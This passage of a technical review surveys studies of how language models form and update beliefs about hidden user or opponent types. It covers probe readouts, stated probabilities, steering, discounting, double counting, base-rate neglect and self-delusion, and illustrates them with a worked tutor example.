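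The readouts can disagree badly. After Bayesian teaching, for example, Qwen 2.5 7B chose flights well, but its answers about the user's preferences were nearly useless. Such a disagreement could mean that the model has several inconsistent beliefs, or that it has one belief that some readouts measure poorly.

### Opponents with hidden types

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* compares probes, stated beliefs and choices in games where the hidden type belongs to an opponent. In the simplest game, the model and its opponent each pick A or B each round, and the opponent follows a fixed strategy that the model must infer from past moves. The other games are a form of poker and The Chameleon, in which players give one-word clues and try to identify the one player who doesn't know the secret word. The models were Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20B.

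The experimenters fitted probes to the activations just before the model chose its move, and separately asked the model what it believed. The probes were more accurate than the model's stated beliefs about the opponent's strategy, the equilibrium of the game, an opponent's card and the identity of the chameleon. They were less accurate in the fifth test, on the secret word, where the experimenters could not train an ordinary probe and instead compared activations with the model's internal representations of the candidate words.

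The probes had an advantage because they learned from labelled games, while the model was only asked a question. To check whether the probes were solving the problem themselves, the experimenters fitted the same kind of formula directly to the moves and payoffs. This did almost as well as the probe on the opponent's strategy, which is nearly a count of past moves, but stayed near chance on the equilibrium and the opponent's type. The model had therefore done some of the inference itself, and its stated answer left out part of the result.

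The decoded beliefs became less coherent as the games went on, as measured by the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. In early rounds, they scored much higher than the stated beliefs. The decoded beliefs' score fell below half its initial value by round 10 of the simple game and by turn 3 of the other two. Uneven memory may be part of the reason, since an exact Bayesian updater gives the same move the same weight in any round. At round 15, the opponent's first and latest moves were easy to decode from Llama's activations, while the moves in the middle were the hardest.

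The models also made poor use of what they had inferred. The experimenters calculated the best response to each decoded belief, the action with the highest expected payoff if that belief were right. These responses would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of the simple games. For Llama, they would have achieved 96% of the improvement available to a player who knew the opponent's true strategy. Llama's own play achieved only 34% of the improvement from random to optimal play.

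Part of this gap is unrelated to the model's beliefs. In the game that the paper prints as an example, action B yields 9.6 or 7.9 points and action A yields 4.2 or 4.4, so B is better whatever the opponent does. No belief about the opponent could explain the mistake of playing A there. When the experimenters wrote the decoded belief into the prompt, the models' moves changed a good deal, but their payoffs did not consistently improve. This suggests that the models had trouble working out the best action even when they were given the belief.

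To test whether the decoded beliefs influenced the moves, the experimenters steered the models by adding the probe's direction to their activations as they ran. The results suggest that the beliefs influenced the moves, but only weakly. Steering brought the models' play closer to the intended strategy in about 70% of trials of the simple game, where chance is 50%, but it worked no better than chance for gpt-oss-20B in poker.

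The link between a model's beliefs about the user and its choices isn't always weak. The Bayesian-taught Gemma chose flights about as well as its decoded beliefs allowed, and it had been trained to make this kind of choice from evidence about a user.

### Probes for the user's age, gender and status

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for beliefs about users directly in the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B. They had language models write conversations in which the user had a given age, gender, level of education or socioeconomic status, and fitted probes to Llama's activations as it read them. "Reading" probes, which used the activations after an added sentence beginning "I think the age of this user is" (or the equivalent for another attribute), were right 94% to 98% of the time. "Control" probes, which used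 the activations at the end of the user's last message, were right 91% to 96% of the time. Chen and colleagues then built a dashboard that showed people the chatbot's current beliefs about them and let them change those beliefs.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, concludes that these probe scores can neither establish nor rule out an internal model of the user. Garg trained a simple classifier on the words and letter sequences in the same conversations, without any language model, and it was right 92% to 98% of the time. The prompts for the conversations specified users who reflected their attribute, so the wording revealed it.

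The interventions in the dashboard study are more convincing, because word counting cannot explain their results. Chen and colleagues steered the chatbot towards opposite values of an attribute, such as high and low socioeconomic status, and collected its answers to 30 questions for each attribute. When they steered with the control probes, GPT-4 could tell which answer came from which setting for 93% to 100% of the questions. For example, the chatbot originally offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after steering towards low status it said there were no direct flights. The reading probes identified users more accurately but were worse at changing the replies, succeeding on 80% to 93% of the questions. The probe that reads an attribute most accurately is therefore not necessarily the one closest to what drives the model's behaviour.

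*Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, a small project on Llama-3.2 3B, used the age conversations from the dashboard study to test what happens when the user changes. In 48 test conversations, someone of a different age took over after two messages without saying so. The probe's reading switched to the new age group within zero to two turns on average, depending on the group. When the user announced the change, the reading switched almost immediately. But when asked for the user's age group, the model nearly always answered "child".

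The quick switch shows that the reading can change, but it is hard to attribute the switch to a belief. In one conversation, a child talks about a pirate teddy bear and the next message asks for a memo about project deadlines. A classifier that used only the latest message would switch just as fast. An exact Bayesian updater that assumed a fixed user would also use the earlier messages, so it might need more evidence before switching.

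Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, used real conversations to avoid obvious cues. They read a model's beliefs about 13 user attributes from its output probabilities, then trained a small add-on to compress the model's activations into 128 numbers. A second copy of the model had to reproduce the same beliefs from only those numbers, without seeing the conversation. With Llama-3.1-8B, steering through the compressed numbers changed the model's answer about the user 78% of the time, compared with 21% for steering the ordinary activations and 13% for a random direction.

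This is the best evidence here for a compact state that both contains a model's beliefs about a user and can change them. But the state doesn't fully separate the user's attributes, since steering one also changed the answers about the others 37% of the time. Holmov and colleagues also trained probes on messages with explicit cues about the user. These probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on new messages with explicit cues, where 1 is perfect classification, but only about 0.4 on natural conversations. The scores measure how well the probes matched the model's own belief, not the truth about the user, so a probe trained on people who announce their type may misread what the model infers about people who don't.

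### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, reach a more favourable conclusion from outputs alone. They ask whether a single hidden number for each case can predict a model's answers to many different questions about that case. For the tutor, one number would have to predict the probability the tutor states, the lesson it picks and whether it would accept a bet on the child's type.

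They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they collected 16 outputs, of which three were judgments of probability and 13 were decisions. They then fitted a statistical model in which each case has one hidden belief z, and the chance of choosing action j follows

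log-odds of choosing j = αⱼ + βⱼ · log-odds of z.

The constants αⱼ and βⱼ are the same for every case, and βⱼ must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes the action more likely. To test the fit, Smolin and Wilder inferred z for each new case from some of its outputs and used that value to predict the rest.

For the most capable models, predictions based on one hidden number per case ranked cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the outputs. Adding a second hidden number brought no detectable improvement. In the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other outputs combined, so someone who can only ask the model for its probability loses little. Weaker models did much worse on both counts. They also treated equivalent decisions differently, and often needed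 a stronger belief to act when the decision was framed as a bet.

Yamin and colleagues also tested the link between statements and choices by checking whether a model's decision helps predict a patient's true diagnosis once its stated probability is known. The decision should not help if the stated probability reflects all the model's information about the patient. Suppose the tutor says 0.75 for two children but chooses a story for one and a pump for the other. If such choices turn out to be right more often than the stated numbers can explain, the tutor must have information that its numbers leave out.

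In all 16 combinations of model and medical task, the decision carried some extra information of this kind. Knowing the decision reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by about 5% on average for GPT-5 at high effort and for DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. On heart disease, the reduction was between 10% and 22% for every model. In 15 of the 16 combinations, the models' decisions also moved in a consistent direction as their stated probabilities rose, or at least did not clearly move against them. The strongest models therefore acted approximately on the beliefs they stated, even though those beliefs had failed the averaging test described earlier.

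### Separating bad beliefs from bad choices

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measure how much each kind of error costs. They compare three actions: the one that is best under the exact posterior, the one that would be best if the model's stated belief were correct, and the one the model actually takes. Then

total loss = loss from the belief + loss from the choice.

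The loss from the belief is the reward given up by following the stated belief instead of the exact one. The loss from the choice is the further reward given up by not following the stated belief. Suppose the exact belief in "story" is 0.43, and the tutor states 0.60 but picks the hands-on lesson. Under its stated belief, it would have picked a story lesson, which is worth 4.3 points instead of 5.7, so the loss from the belief is 1.4 points. Picking the hands-on lesson recovers those points, so the loss from the choice is −1.4 and the total loss is zero. A negative loss from the choice is a sign that the model used a better belief than the one it stated.

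Sun and colleagues gave models tables of past cases and asked them to make a prediction and a decision about a new case. On the simplest tables, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost no reward when they reasoned before answering. On harder tables, Gemini and Claude lost reward mainly because their beliefs were inaccurate. When GPT-5.5 answered without reasoning, it lost reward through its choices even on simple tables. Even when given the correct probabilities, it chose the action they implied only 87% to 90% of the time without reasoning, but did so reliably with medium reasoning effort. Much of the gap between belief and action may therefore come from too little calculation.

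"Bayesian Belief Tracking over Hidden User Types in Language-Model Agents" also found that training smaller models to state better beliefs did not necessarily improve their decisions, and that training them to make better decisions did not improve their stated beliefs. A designer who trains a tutor to name the child's type correctly would have to check separately whether its lessons get better.

### Why the results differ

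These findings conflict less than their main conclusions suggest. Smolin and Wilder got their favourable results from the most capable models they tested, such as GPT-5.6 Terra. They also tested Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, two of the three models in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, and found that coherence rose with capability. The game study's prompt allowed only the letter of an action as a reply, so its models could not write out the kind of reasoning that made such a difference to GPT-5.5.

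The tests also differ in whether they penalize a badly chosen threshold. Smolin and Wilder let their statistical model learn the threshold at which a language model acts, so a tutor that always waited for a belief of 0.8 before choosing the story, when 0.5 was enough, could fit perfectly while losing points on many lessons. The best-response comparison in the game study counts every such loss. Smolin and Wilder also ran a stricter test that took the thresholds from the instructions, and the best models still did well on it.

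Most importantly, the 16 outputs describe a single moment. A tutor's belief might go from 0.5 to 0.6 after the first reply, when the exact belief is 0.75, and then to 0.94. If the tutor stated those numbers, chose lessons by them and accepted bets that matched them, it would pass Smolin and Wilder's test at every turn despite the wrong first update. The coherence score in the games does measure changes between turns, and the decoded beliefs deteriorated on that measure. Nobody has shown that the strongest models keep one belief about a user, and update it properly, over a long conversation.

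Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write several separate lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which line of reasoning preceded them. The belief seems to depend partly on the model and partly on the text it has just written. A tutor that reasons afresh before every message could therefore change its estimate of a child who has said nothing new.

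### A test with users in conversation

An experiment that combines the methods could settle most of this. It needs simulated children with known types and free-text replies with known exact likelihoods. A program can provide both by drawing the kind of reply from a table, such as the one with 0.6 and 0.2, and then picking a random sentence from a pool written for that kind. Both types of children would share the pools, so the choice of sentence would add no evidence. A "yes" should favour "story" after some of the tutor's questions and "hands-on" after others, so that counting the child's words alone cannot identify the type.

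After each of perhaps 20 turns, the experimenters would copy the conversation separately for each question, so that one question could not influence the answer to another. They would collect the model's stated belief, its output probabilities, a probe reading where they have access to activations, and a dozen choices of lesson with different rewards. For each turn, they could then fit one hidden number to half of these outputs and use it to predict the rest. If the results of Smolin and Wilder extend to conversation, the predictions for a strong model should be as good at turn 15 as at turn 1. If the pattern from the games holds, the number will respond less and less to the evidence, and the model will choose worse lessons than the number supports.

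The experimenters should also rerun each conversation with one reply changed. The story-like answer to the tutor's first question has a likelihood ratio of 3, and the other answer has a ratio of 0.5. Replacing the first with the second should divide the final odds on "story" by six, no matter when the tutor asks the question. If every readout changes by the same wrong factor, say two, the model has one belief and updates it badly. If the stated odds fall by a factor of six but the lessons hardly change, the model updates its belief correctly but fails to act on it.

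## Whether beliefs move by the right amount as evidence accumulates

A tutor could hold one consistent belief about a child, base every lesson on it, and still teach badly by revising it too much or too little after each of the child's replies. Three causes recur in tests of language models: a model may discount old evidence, count the same evidence twice, or ignore the base rate, which is how common each type of user is.

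### The three errors in the tutor's numbers

With exact updating, the child's two replies move the odds on "story" from 1:1 to 3:1 and then to 15:1. A tutor that discounts earlier evidence raises its previous odds to a power γ below 1 before each update. If γ is 0.5, the odds of 3:1 shrink to about 1.7:1 before the second reply multiplies them by 5. A tutor that double counts multiplies the odds by 5 again when the child rephrases the second reply. A tutor that ignores the base rate starts from even odds even when only 20% of its pupils are story learners.

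| Error | Odds on "story" | Resulting belief | Exact belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting with γ = 0.5 | √3 × 5 ≈ 8.7 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Counting a restated reply twice | 3 × 5 × 5 = 75 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Ignoring a base rate of 0.2 | 3 × 5 = 15 | 0.94 | 0.79 |

Discounting limits how strong the belief can become, though this is hard to see after only two replies. Suppose every reply has a likelihood ratio of 3. The exact odds triple each time, while the discounted odds settle at 9:1, because √9 × 3 = 9. The tutor's belief therefore never passes 0.90, however long the child keeps asking for stories. With milder discounting the limit is much higher. It would be above 9,000:1 with γ at 0.88, the value that best fitted Llama 3.1 8B on coin flips.

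Discounting also weakens the prior's influence. A tutor that starts from the correct base rate of 0.2 and discounts with γ = 0.5 ends at 0.86, above the exact posterior of 0.79, so a model that forgets can look like one that overreacts. Changing the order of the evidence helps tell them apart. From even odds, the discounting tutor ends at 0.90 if the stronger reply comes last and 0.87 if it comes first, while an exact updater ends at 0.94 in either order.

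People often ignore base rates too. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites research showing that they do better with natural frequencies, which are counts of cases instead of probabilities. Expressed as counts, 20 of 100 pupils are story learners, and 6 of those 20 would give both replies. Of the 80 hands-on learners, only 1.6 would on average. Story learners are therefore 6 of every 7.6 pupils who give both replies, or 79%.

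### Coin flips with the counting already done

The coin test in BayesBench, the benchmark from Samanta and colleagues, examines the size of updates and requires the model to remember almost nothing. The prompt gives the number of heads and tails so far, and the model predicts the next flip. If every bias is equally likely at first, the exact probability of heads is (heads + 1) / (flips + 2). After 7 heads in 10 flips, for example, it is 8/12, or about 0.67.

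BayesBench tested seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on 100 flips of coins that land heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. As in its other experiments, it read each prediction from the probabilities of the option letters and rotated the options to cancel position bias.

The models' beliefs usually moved in the right direction, and the larger models distinguished the three coins more clearly. But smaller models' beliefs often stayed too close to one half, and larger models' beliefs often moved too far towards 0 or 1. Forgetting probably doesn't explain either error, since the totals were in the prompt.

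The number of flips per message also affected accuracy, mostly in small models, although an exact updater would give the same answer however the flips were grouped. Qwen 3B was off by an average of 26 percentage points when it received one flip per message and by 15 when it received ten.

The overshoot may come from the prompt rather than from a bad belief. The prompt asks for a prediction and allows only a one-letter answer. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, predicting heads every time is right most often, so a model that had worked out the bias perfectly might still give "heads" a probability close to 1. Samanta and colleagues interpret the overshoot as over-updating, but their measure can't distinguish an extreme belief from a sensible guess. Asking the model for the probability of heads would be a fairer test.

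### Better on the user's type, worse on the next rating

Samanta and colleagues' film test is closer to the tutor's problem because it has hidden user types. They built the types from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. They subtracted each person's average from their ratings, so that harsh and generous raters with the same tastes would look alike, and then grouped people by the genres they preferred. This gave four types: fans of dark thrillers (12% of users), family films (18%), blockbusters (28%), and arthouse films and classics (42%).

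The prompt listed each type's share of users and its average rating for 50 films. Meaningless labels replaced the titles and genres, so the models couldn't use information about films from their training. The experimenters then showed the models a new user's ratings of the 50 films one at a time, asking along the way which type the user was and how the user would rate one further film. The table gives each model's average total variation distance from the exact answer, on a scale of 0 to 100.

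| Model | Distance on the user's type | Distance on the further film's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| Llama 8B | 61.9 | 39.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 51.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |
| Llama 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |

The distance on the type falls from 61 for the smallest Llama to 45 for the largest, while the distance on the rating rises from 28 to 53. The Qwen models show the same pattern. Even the best of these beliefs about the type is far from exact.

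A model can infer the user's type more accurately than another model and still score worse on the rating if it puts too much probability on a single answer. Suppose the exact probabilities for one to five stars are 0.05, 0.10, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.20. An uninformed model that gives each rating 0.20 is at a distance of 25 from these probabilities. A model that correctly identifies four stars as the most likely rating, but gives it a probability of 1, is at a distance of 60. Yet the second model's average prediction of 4.0 stars is closer to the exact average of 3.6 than the first model's 3.0.

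Something like this probably happened in the experiment. As ratings accumulated, the error in the models' average predictions generally fell or levelled off, so they made some use of the user's history. Some models predicted slightly better when they were told their own best guess about the user's type.

Part of the gap arises because the models were given only average ratings, while the exact calculation used the full distribution. For example, one type might always give a film three stars, while another gives it one or five stars with equal probability. Both types average three stars, so a five-star rating barely helps someone who knows only the averages to tell them apart, but it rules out the first type in the exact calculation.

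The rating question also put the models at a disadvantage. To stop them from looking up the answer, Samanta and colleagues left the film in question out of the list of average ratings, but the exact calculation still used each type's true ratings for it. Even a model certain of the user's type would have had to guess that type's opinion of the film from its anonymous feature labels. The transcript also contained the model's own earlier guesses about the type, which may have anchored the later ones.

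All seven models faced these handicaps, so they alone don't explain why the larger models did worse on ratings. Overconfident answers are a better explanation and would also account for the overshoot with coins. A tutor with this fault would often identify the child's type but be too sure how the child would respond to a particular lesson.

### Forgetting, in a task that rewards it

Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, tested discounting directly. Their filter works like the tutor's first error:

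new belief in θ ∝ likelihood of the new observation given θ × (previous belief in θ)^γ,

where θ is the hidden quantity. At γ = 1 this is the exact update, and as γ approaches 0 only the latest observation counts. For a coin with every bias equally likely at first, it is the same as multiplying the old counts of heads and tails by γ, which is the updater that Gupta and colleagues fitted.

Zhang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 2B, each with and without instruction tuning, on two sequences of 100 observations. One sequence came from a loaded die and the other from a bell curve with an average of 2. The γ that best matched each model's predictions was below 1 on both tasks, and instruction tuning lowered it further. Gupta and colleagues had found the opposite effect in Mistral 7B, so the effect of tuning may depend on the task or the prompt.

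Halfway through the two sequences, the die began to favor a different face and the average of the bell curve dropped from 2 to −2. Gradually forgetting older observations helps an updater adjust to such a change. After 25 observations from the new curve, an updater that weighted every observation equally would estimate an average of about 0.7, while one with γ = 0.9 would estimate about −1.7.

Zhang and colleagues fitted the filter to the models' predictions, not to the truth, so a model that weighted all observations equally would still have had γ = 1 despite the change. But a good updater that allowed for change would also give less weight to the old observations once the new ones stopped matching them, and its best-fitting γ would be below 1. The result therefore shows that these models gave old evidence less weight in a task where they should have, but not that they would do the same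 for a child whose learning style stays fixed. Fitting γ to the first 50 observations alone would have helped to settle this, but Zhang and colleagues fitted one value to the whole sequence.

They also conclude that the models are "proficient discounted updaters", because the gap between a model and its best-fitting filter was typically less than 13% of the total error. The rest of the error is the gap between the filter and the truth, which includes the mistakes any learner would make just after an unannounced change. A small percentage is therefore only modest evidence of good updating.

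Tran, Steenhuis and colleagues (2026) use the same formula in *Forgetting as a Feature* and argue that forgetting helps models adapt. But their results are for a different method, which prompts a model to correct itself when its confidence drops, so they add no independent support.

*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) gives better support for the claim that old evidence loses weight. In its simulated court trials, models became much less likely to convict when weak evidence followed strong evidence. The order of the evidence affected both large and small models, even when the prompt told them to update as Bayesians.

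Discounting would produce this pattern. Suppose the child's first reply has a likelihood ratio of 5 in favour of "story" and the second has a ratio of 1.2. After the second reply, the exact belief in "story" rises from 0.83 to 0.86, but with γ = 0.5 it falls to 0.73, even though both replies favour "story". A model that averaged the strength of the evidence instead of adding it up would also become less certain, so the trials don't establish which rule the models follow.

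### Base rates and step sizes in poker

Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, collected 1,084 beliefs about an opponent's cards from Llama 3.1 70B in two-player poker. They compared these beliefs with two exact calculations, one based only on the cards and the other also on the opponent's actions.

The model gave weak, or "trash," hands a probability of 17%, when the exact figure was 66%. Ilanyan and Jain call this severe base-rate neglect. An error of that size carries through every later update. If the opponent then did something three times as likely with a good hand as with a trash hand, the exact probability of trash would fall from 66% to 39%. Starting from 17%, the same correct update would give 6%.

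The updates were also three to six times too large, and their correlation with the exact updates was only about 0.06. The model seemed to change its beliefs by roughly the same amount whatever the evidence. A tutor like this would update about as much after hearing "I suppose stories are all right" as after hearing "I read stories every night".

Despite these large steps, the model's beliefs stayed slightly closer to the calculation that ignored the opponent's actions than to the one that used them, by 0.014 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1. This may be because large steps in nearly random directions add little information. The study covers one model in one game, and reading a poker opponent who may be bluffing is harder than reading most users.

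### Why size may change the direction of the error

Small models get little out of the evidence, so their beliefs hardly move, which explains the first half of the pattern with coins. The small untrained models that stopped improving after one round of flight choices are consistent with this explanation. But larger models don't always update well either. The beliefs of 32- and 70-billion-parameter models also tracked the evidence less well late in strategic games.

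The reason larger models overshoot is less clear. Samanta and colleagues connect it to earlier findings that post-training makes models overconfident, including OpenAI's report that it worsened GPT-4's calibration. That explanation would make sense if post-training rewards decisive answers. But all seven of their models were instruction-tuned, so they can't separate the effect of tuning from that of size.

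Imran and colleagues found that models without instruction tuning under-reacted at every size tested. This is consistent with tuning causing the overshoot, but the comparison is weak because they measured updates against each model's own likelihoods, while the coin test used an exact posterior. Running the coin test on tuned and untuned versions of each model would separate the two explanations. So far, the evidence for a switch from under-reacting to overshooting comes mainly from one task and two model families. The poker result is consistent with the switch, but it has no smaller model for comparison.

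### Repeated evidence, from small models to the frontier

Ordinary text can easily make models double-count evidence. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) gave models news reports of false claims about invented people and let them answer "true", "unsure" or "false". Gemini Pro accepted 11% of the claims after one report, 59% after three identical copies, and all of them after three differently worded reports. Telling the models that the copies were reprints of a single story made no significant difference for two of the four tested, phi4 and Llama 3.2.

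*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that most models make some allowance for shared sources. The news reports and messages used in the two studies don't have an exact posterior, so neither study can show how large that allowance should be.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested models from the autumn of 2026 on 2,976 problems. In each problem, something is either true or false, and two sources give three reports each. Any single report is right 65% of the time. The problems vary in how far the reports from one source share their errors, from not at all to completely. The prompt states all the probabilities needed for the exact answer.

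Suppose a source reports "true" three times and the prior is one half. The exact belief is 0.86 if the source's errors are independent and 0.74 if they have a correlation of 0.3. If the reports are effectively copies, it is 0.65, the same as after one report. The middle case resembles a child whose good mood affects several replies to the tutor. The later replies still give some evidence about learning style, but less than the first.

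Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, both set to low reasoning effort, were almost perfect. Their answers were within 0.001 of the exact posterior in 2,974 and 2,975 of the problems. Two smaller models, with reasoning switched off, made opposite mistakes:

- Claude Haiku 5.5 double counted. It treated three fully dependent reports as worth about 2.9 independent ones, which would put the belief at 0.86 where 0.65 is right.
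- GPT-6 Luna barely moved. In more than half the problems, its answer simply matched the prior.

Writing out the calculation may account for much of this difference. In a follow-up on 998 of the problems, Shao and colleagues told Haiku not to show any reasoning. Its average answer length fell from 189 tokens to 15, and the number of answers within 0.001 of the exact posterior fell from 375 to 75. They ran the follow-up at a different time, so the instruction may not be the only cause.

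Instructions meant to prevent double counting can make a model's beliefs worse. Shao and colleagues told the models to count only the first report from each source. Opus and Sol followed the instruction, and their beliefs got worse whenever the later reports contained new evidence. Haiku's beliefs improved when dependence between reports was high and got worse when it was low. Similarly, a tutor told to count only a child's first remark about stories would avoid double counting "like I told you", but it would also ignore anything new the child said about them.

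The near-perfect scores also depended on giving the models exact numbers. When the prompt replaced the exact degree of dependence with a verbal description and withheld two related probabilities, Opus was within 0.001 of the exact answer in 319 of 998 problems and Sol in 435, whereas both had matched all 998 with full information. Some decline was inevitable because the exact answer relied on numbers missing from the prompt, but a tutor never has such numbers for a child.

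### Evidence without stated likelihoods

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand et al., 2026) tested frontier models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort, without giving them the likelihoods. The models judged biological hypotheses, such as whether a drug lowers the activity of a gene in a certain kind of cancer cell. They saw up to 16 results from related experiments, one at a time, and gave a new probability after each.

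Igoe and colleagues had no exact posterior, so they judged the updates by whether the hypotheses turned out to be supported. If a result triples a model's odds on a hypothesis, that hypothesis should have three times the odds of being supported as in similar cases where the model's belief hardly moved. They summarized this as a slope on the log-odds scale. A slope of 1 means the updates are the right size on average, and a slope below 1 means they are too large.

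Every model's slope was below 1, which means they all overreacted to evidence. Qwen3-30B, an open model, had a slope of 0.13 when it answered without reasoning, so its updates were about eight times too large. The two frontier models overreacted less. Both ranked true hypotheses above false ones about three times in four, but their probabilities were no more accurate overall than always answering 50%.

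The models updated too much, and their probabilities also tended to be too low. Half the hypotheses in the test were true by design, but the models were not told this by default. Instructing them to start from 50% made their probabilities somewhat more accurate but made them worse at distinguishing true hypotheses from false ones. As with the tutor, the prior and the updates can both be wrong, and correcting the prior does not correct the updates.

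This overreaction can be consistent with the finding by Imran and colleagues that models moved less than half as far as they should have. Imran and colleagues compare a model's update with what its own likelihoods imply, while the overreaction is measured against what the evidence justifies. The same model could therefore move too little by the first standard and too far by the second. Suppose the child's reply has a true likelihood ratio of 3, but the tutor's own likelihoods imply a ratio of 81. If the tutor multiplies its odds by 9, then on the log scale it has moved half as far as its own likelihoods require and twice as far as the evidence justifies.

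Igoe and colleagues corrected most of the overreaction by training Qwen3-30B with a proper scoring rule, which raised its slope from 0.13 to 0.89 when it answered without reasoning. A version trained as a classifier made the most accurate forecasts, but its slope was only 0.41 and it gave early evidence too much weight. A designer who checked only the accuracy of a tutor's beliefs could miss both faults.

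In these frontier tests, the hidden quantity was never a user's type, and Shao and colleagues presented all six reports in a single message. Nobody has published a turn-by-turn comparison of a 2026 frontier model's beliefs with an exact posterior over user types. The closest is the film-ratings test, whose largest model was Llama 3 70B.

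## Whether the agent mistakes its own replies for evidence about the user

About half of any conversation is the agent's own messages, which can be another source of false evidence. A belief function trained on other people's conversations may treat the agent's messages as clues about the user instead of as context for the user's replies.

### An expert who knew where the prize was

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the error with a puzzle. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally common. An expert who knows the arrangement always opens the box with the prize. A model learns from recordings that show only which box the expert opened and what was inside.

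The model predicts the expert well. Before the expert moves, the model gives each box a probability of 0.5. Once the expert opens box 1, the model predicts a prize with certainty, and it is always right because the expert always picks a box with a prize.

When the model then has to play, it imitates the expert by choosing a box at random with the same probabilities, and it chooses box 1. In the recordings, that choice always led to a prize, so the model again predicts a prize with certainty, but now it is right only half the time. It would have been just as certain of a prize if it had chosen box 2. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

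The mistake is to confuse seeing an action with taking it. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a lawn sprinkler whose running time depends on the season. A farmer who finds the sprinkler running has some evidence about the time of year, but gets none from switching it on. An action that somebody sets is called an intervention and is written do(a).

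For a hidden fact θ, an action a and a later observation o, the two posteriors are

conditioning on the action: p(θ | a, o) ∝ p(θ) · p(a | θ) · p(o | θ, a)

treating it as an intervention: p(θ | do(a), o) ∝ p(θ) · p(o | θ, a)

The extra term, p(a | θ), is the probability that an informed expert would take this action if θ were true. In the puzzle, it is 1 for the arrangement that matches the chosen box and 0 for the other, so this term alone makes the belief certain. Without it, the belief stays at 0.5 until the model looks inside the box.

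### The same error with a tutor

Suppose a belief function learns from lessons given by human tutors who knew their pupils. The tutors offered a story to 90% of story learners and 20% of hands-on learners. In their lessons, offering a story has a likelihood ratio of 4.5, which raises the belief that the pupil is a story learner from 0.50 to 0.82.

The tutor agent has no information about its pupil and chooses the first lesson by a coin toss. Before the pupil has said anything, the belief function returns 0.82 if the lesson is a story and 0.11 if it is a building project. The correct belief is 0.50 in both cases.

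A coherence test could miss this error because the belief function is coherent, even though it describes the human tutors' lessons rather than the agent's. The function gives a story a 55% probability, the average of the tutors' two rates. If the agent offered stories at that rate, its average belief would be 0.55 × 0.82 + 0.45 × 0.11 = 0.50, the same as its starting belief.

### Where the training conversations come from

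Whether a learned belief function has this fault depends on who produced its training conversations. The posterior after a whole conversation is

p(u | conversation) ∝ b₀(u) · Π π(aₜ | sₜ, u) · Π T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, u), multiplying over all turns t.

Here π(aₜ | sₜ, u) is the probability that the tutor in the training data would send message aₜ to a user of type u. If that tutor never saw the user's type, this probability is the same for every u. The first product then cancels, as it does for the tutor agent's own messages, leaving only the exact update.

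Log loss pushes a belief function towards the posterior for its training data, with or without the extra term. A belief function trained on lessons by tutors who knew their pupils therefore learns to mistake the agent's replies for evidence about the user, while one trained on lessons by an agent that never saw the user's type does not, even if that agent taught badly. A larger model or more lessons from the same tutors wouldn't help, because even a perfect predictor of the tutors' lessons would make this mistake.

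Synthetic data can have this problem too. If one language model writes both sides of a conversation and its prompt states the user's type, it may write the assistant's lines to suit that type. A belief function trained on such conversations would learn to infer the type from the assistant's lines.

The flight task from Qiu and colleagues may contain a mild version of this problem. In the oracle's training conversations, the assistant's recommendation always matched the user's choice, so a model had no examples showing which to rely on when the two differ. This might have contributed to the oracle-taught models' lower scores, although the user's choice was also available to correct them.

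As an exception, the agent's messages are evidence about the child if the agent chose them using a stored profile from earlier lessons and the belief function has no access to that profile.

### When the user's replies are enough to correct it

Ortega and colleagues point out that the error hardly matters when observations are informative about the hidden fact. If the child says "I hate stories, can we build something?", the belief should end up close to zero whether or not the agent counted its own offer as evidence.

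Weaker replies may not be enough, because the agent can repeat the mistake at every turn. Suppose the child is a hands-on learner, and each reply favours "hands-on" by 3 to 1. The agent chooses the first lesson by coin toss, then always offers the one its belief favours. Assume the human tutors in the training data chose each lesson separately, at the same rates as before. Each offer of a story then multiplies the odds on "story" by 4.5, and each reply divides them by 3.

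| Point in the conversation | Belief in "story" if offers count as evidence | Exact belief |
|---|---|---|
| After the first story offer | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| After the first reply | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| After the second story offer | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| After the second reply | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| After the third story offer | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| After the third reply | 0.77 | 0.04 |

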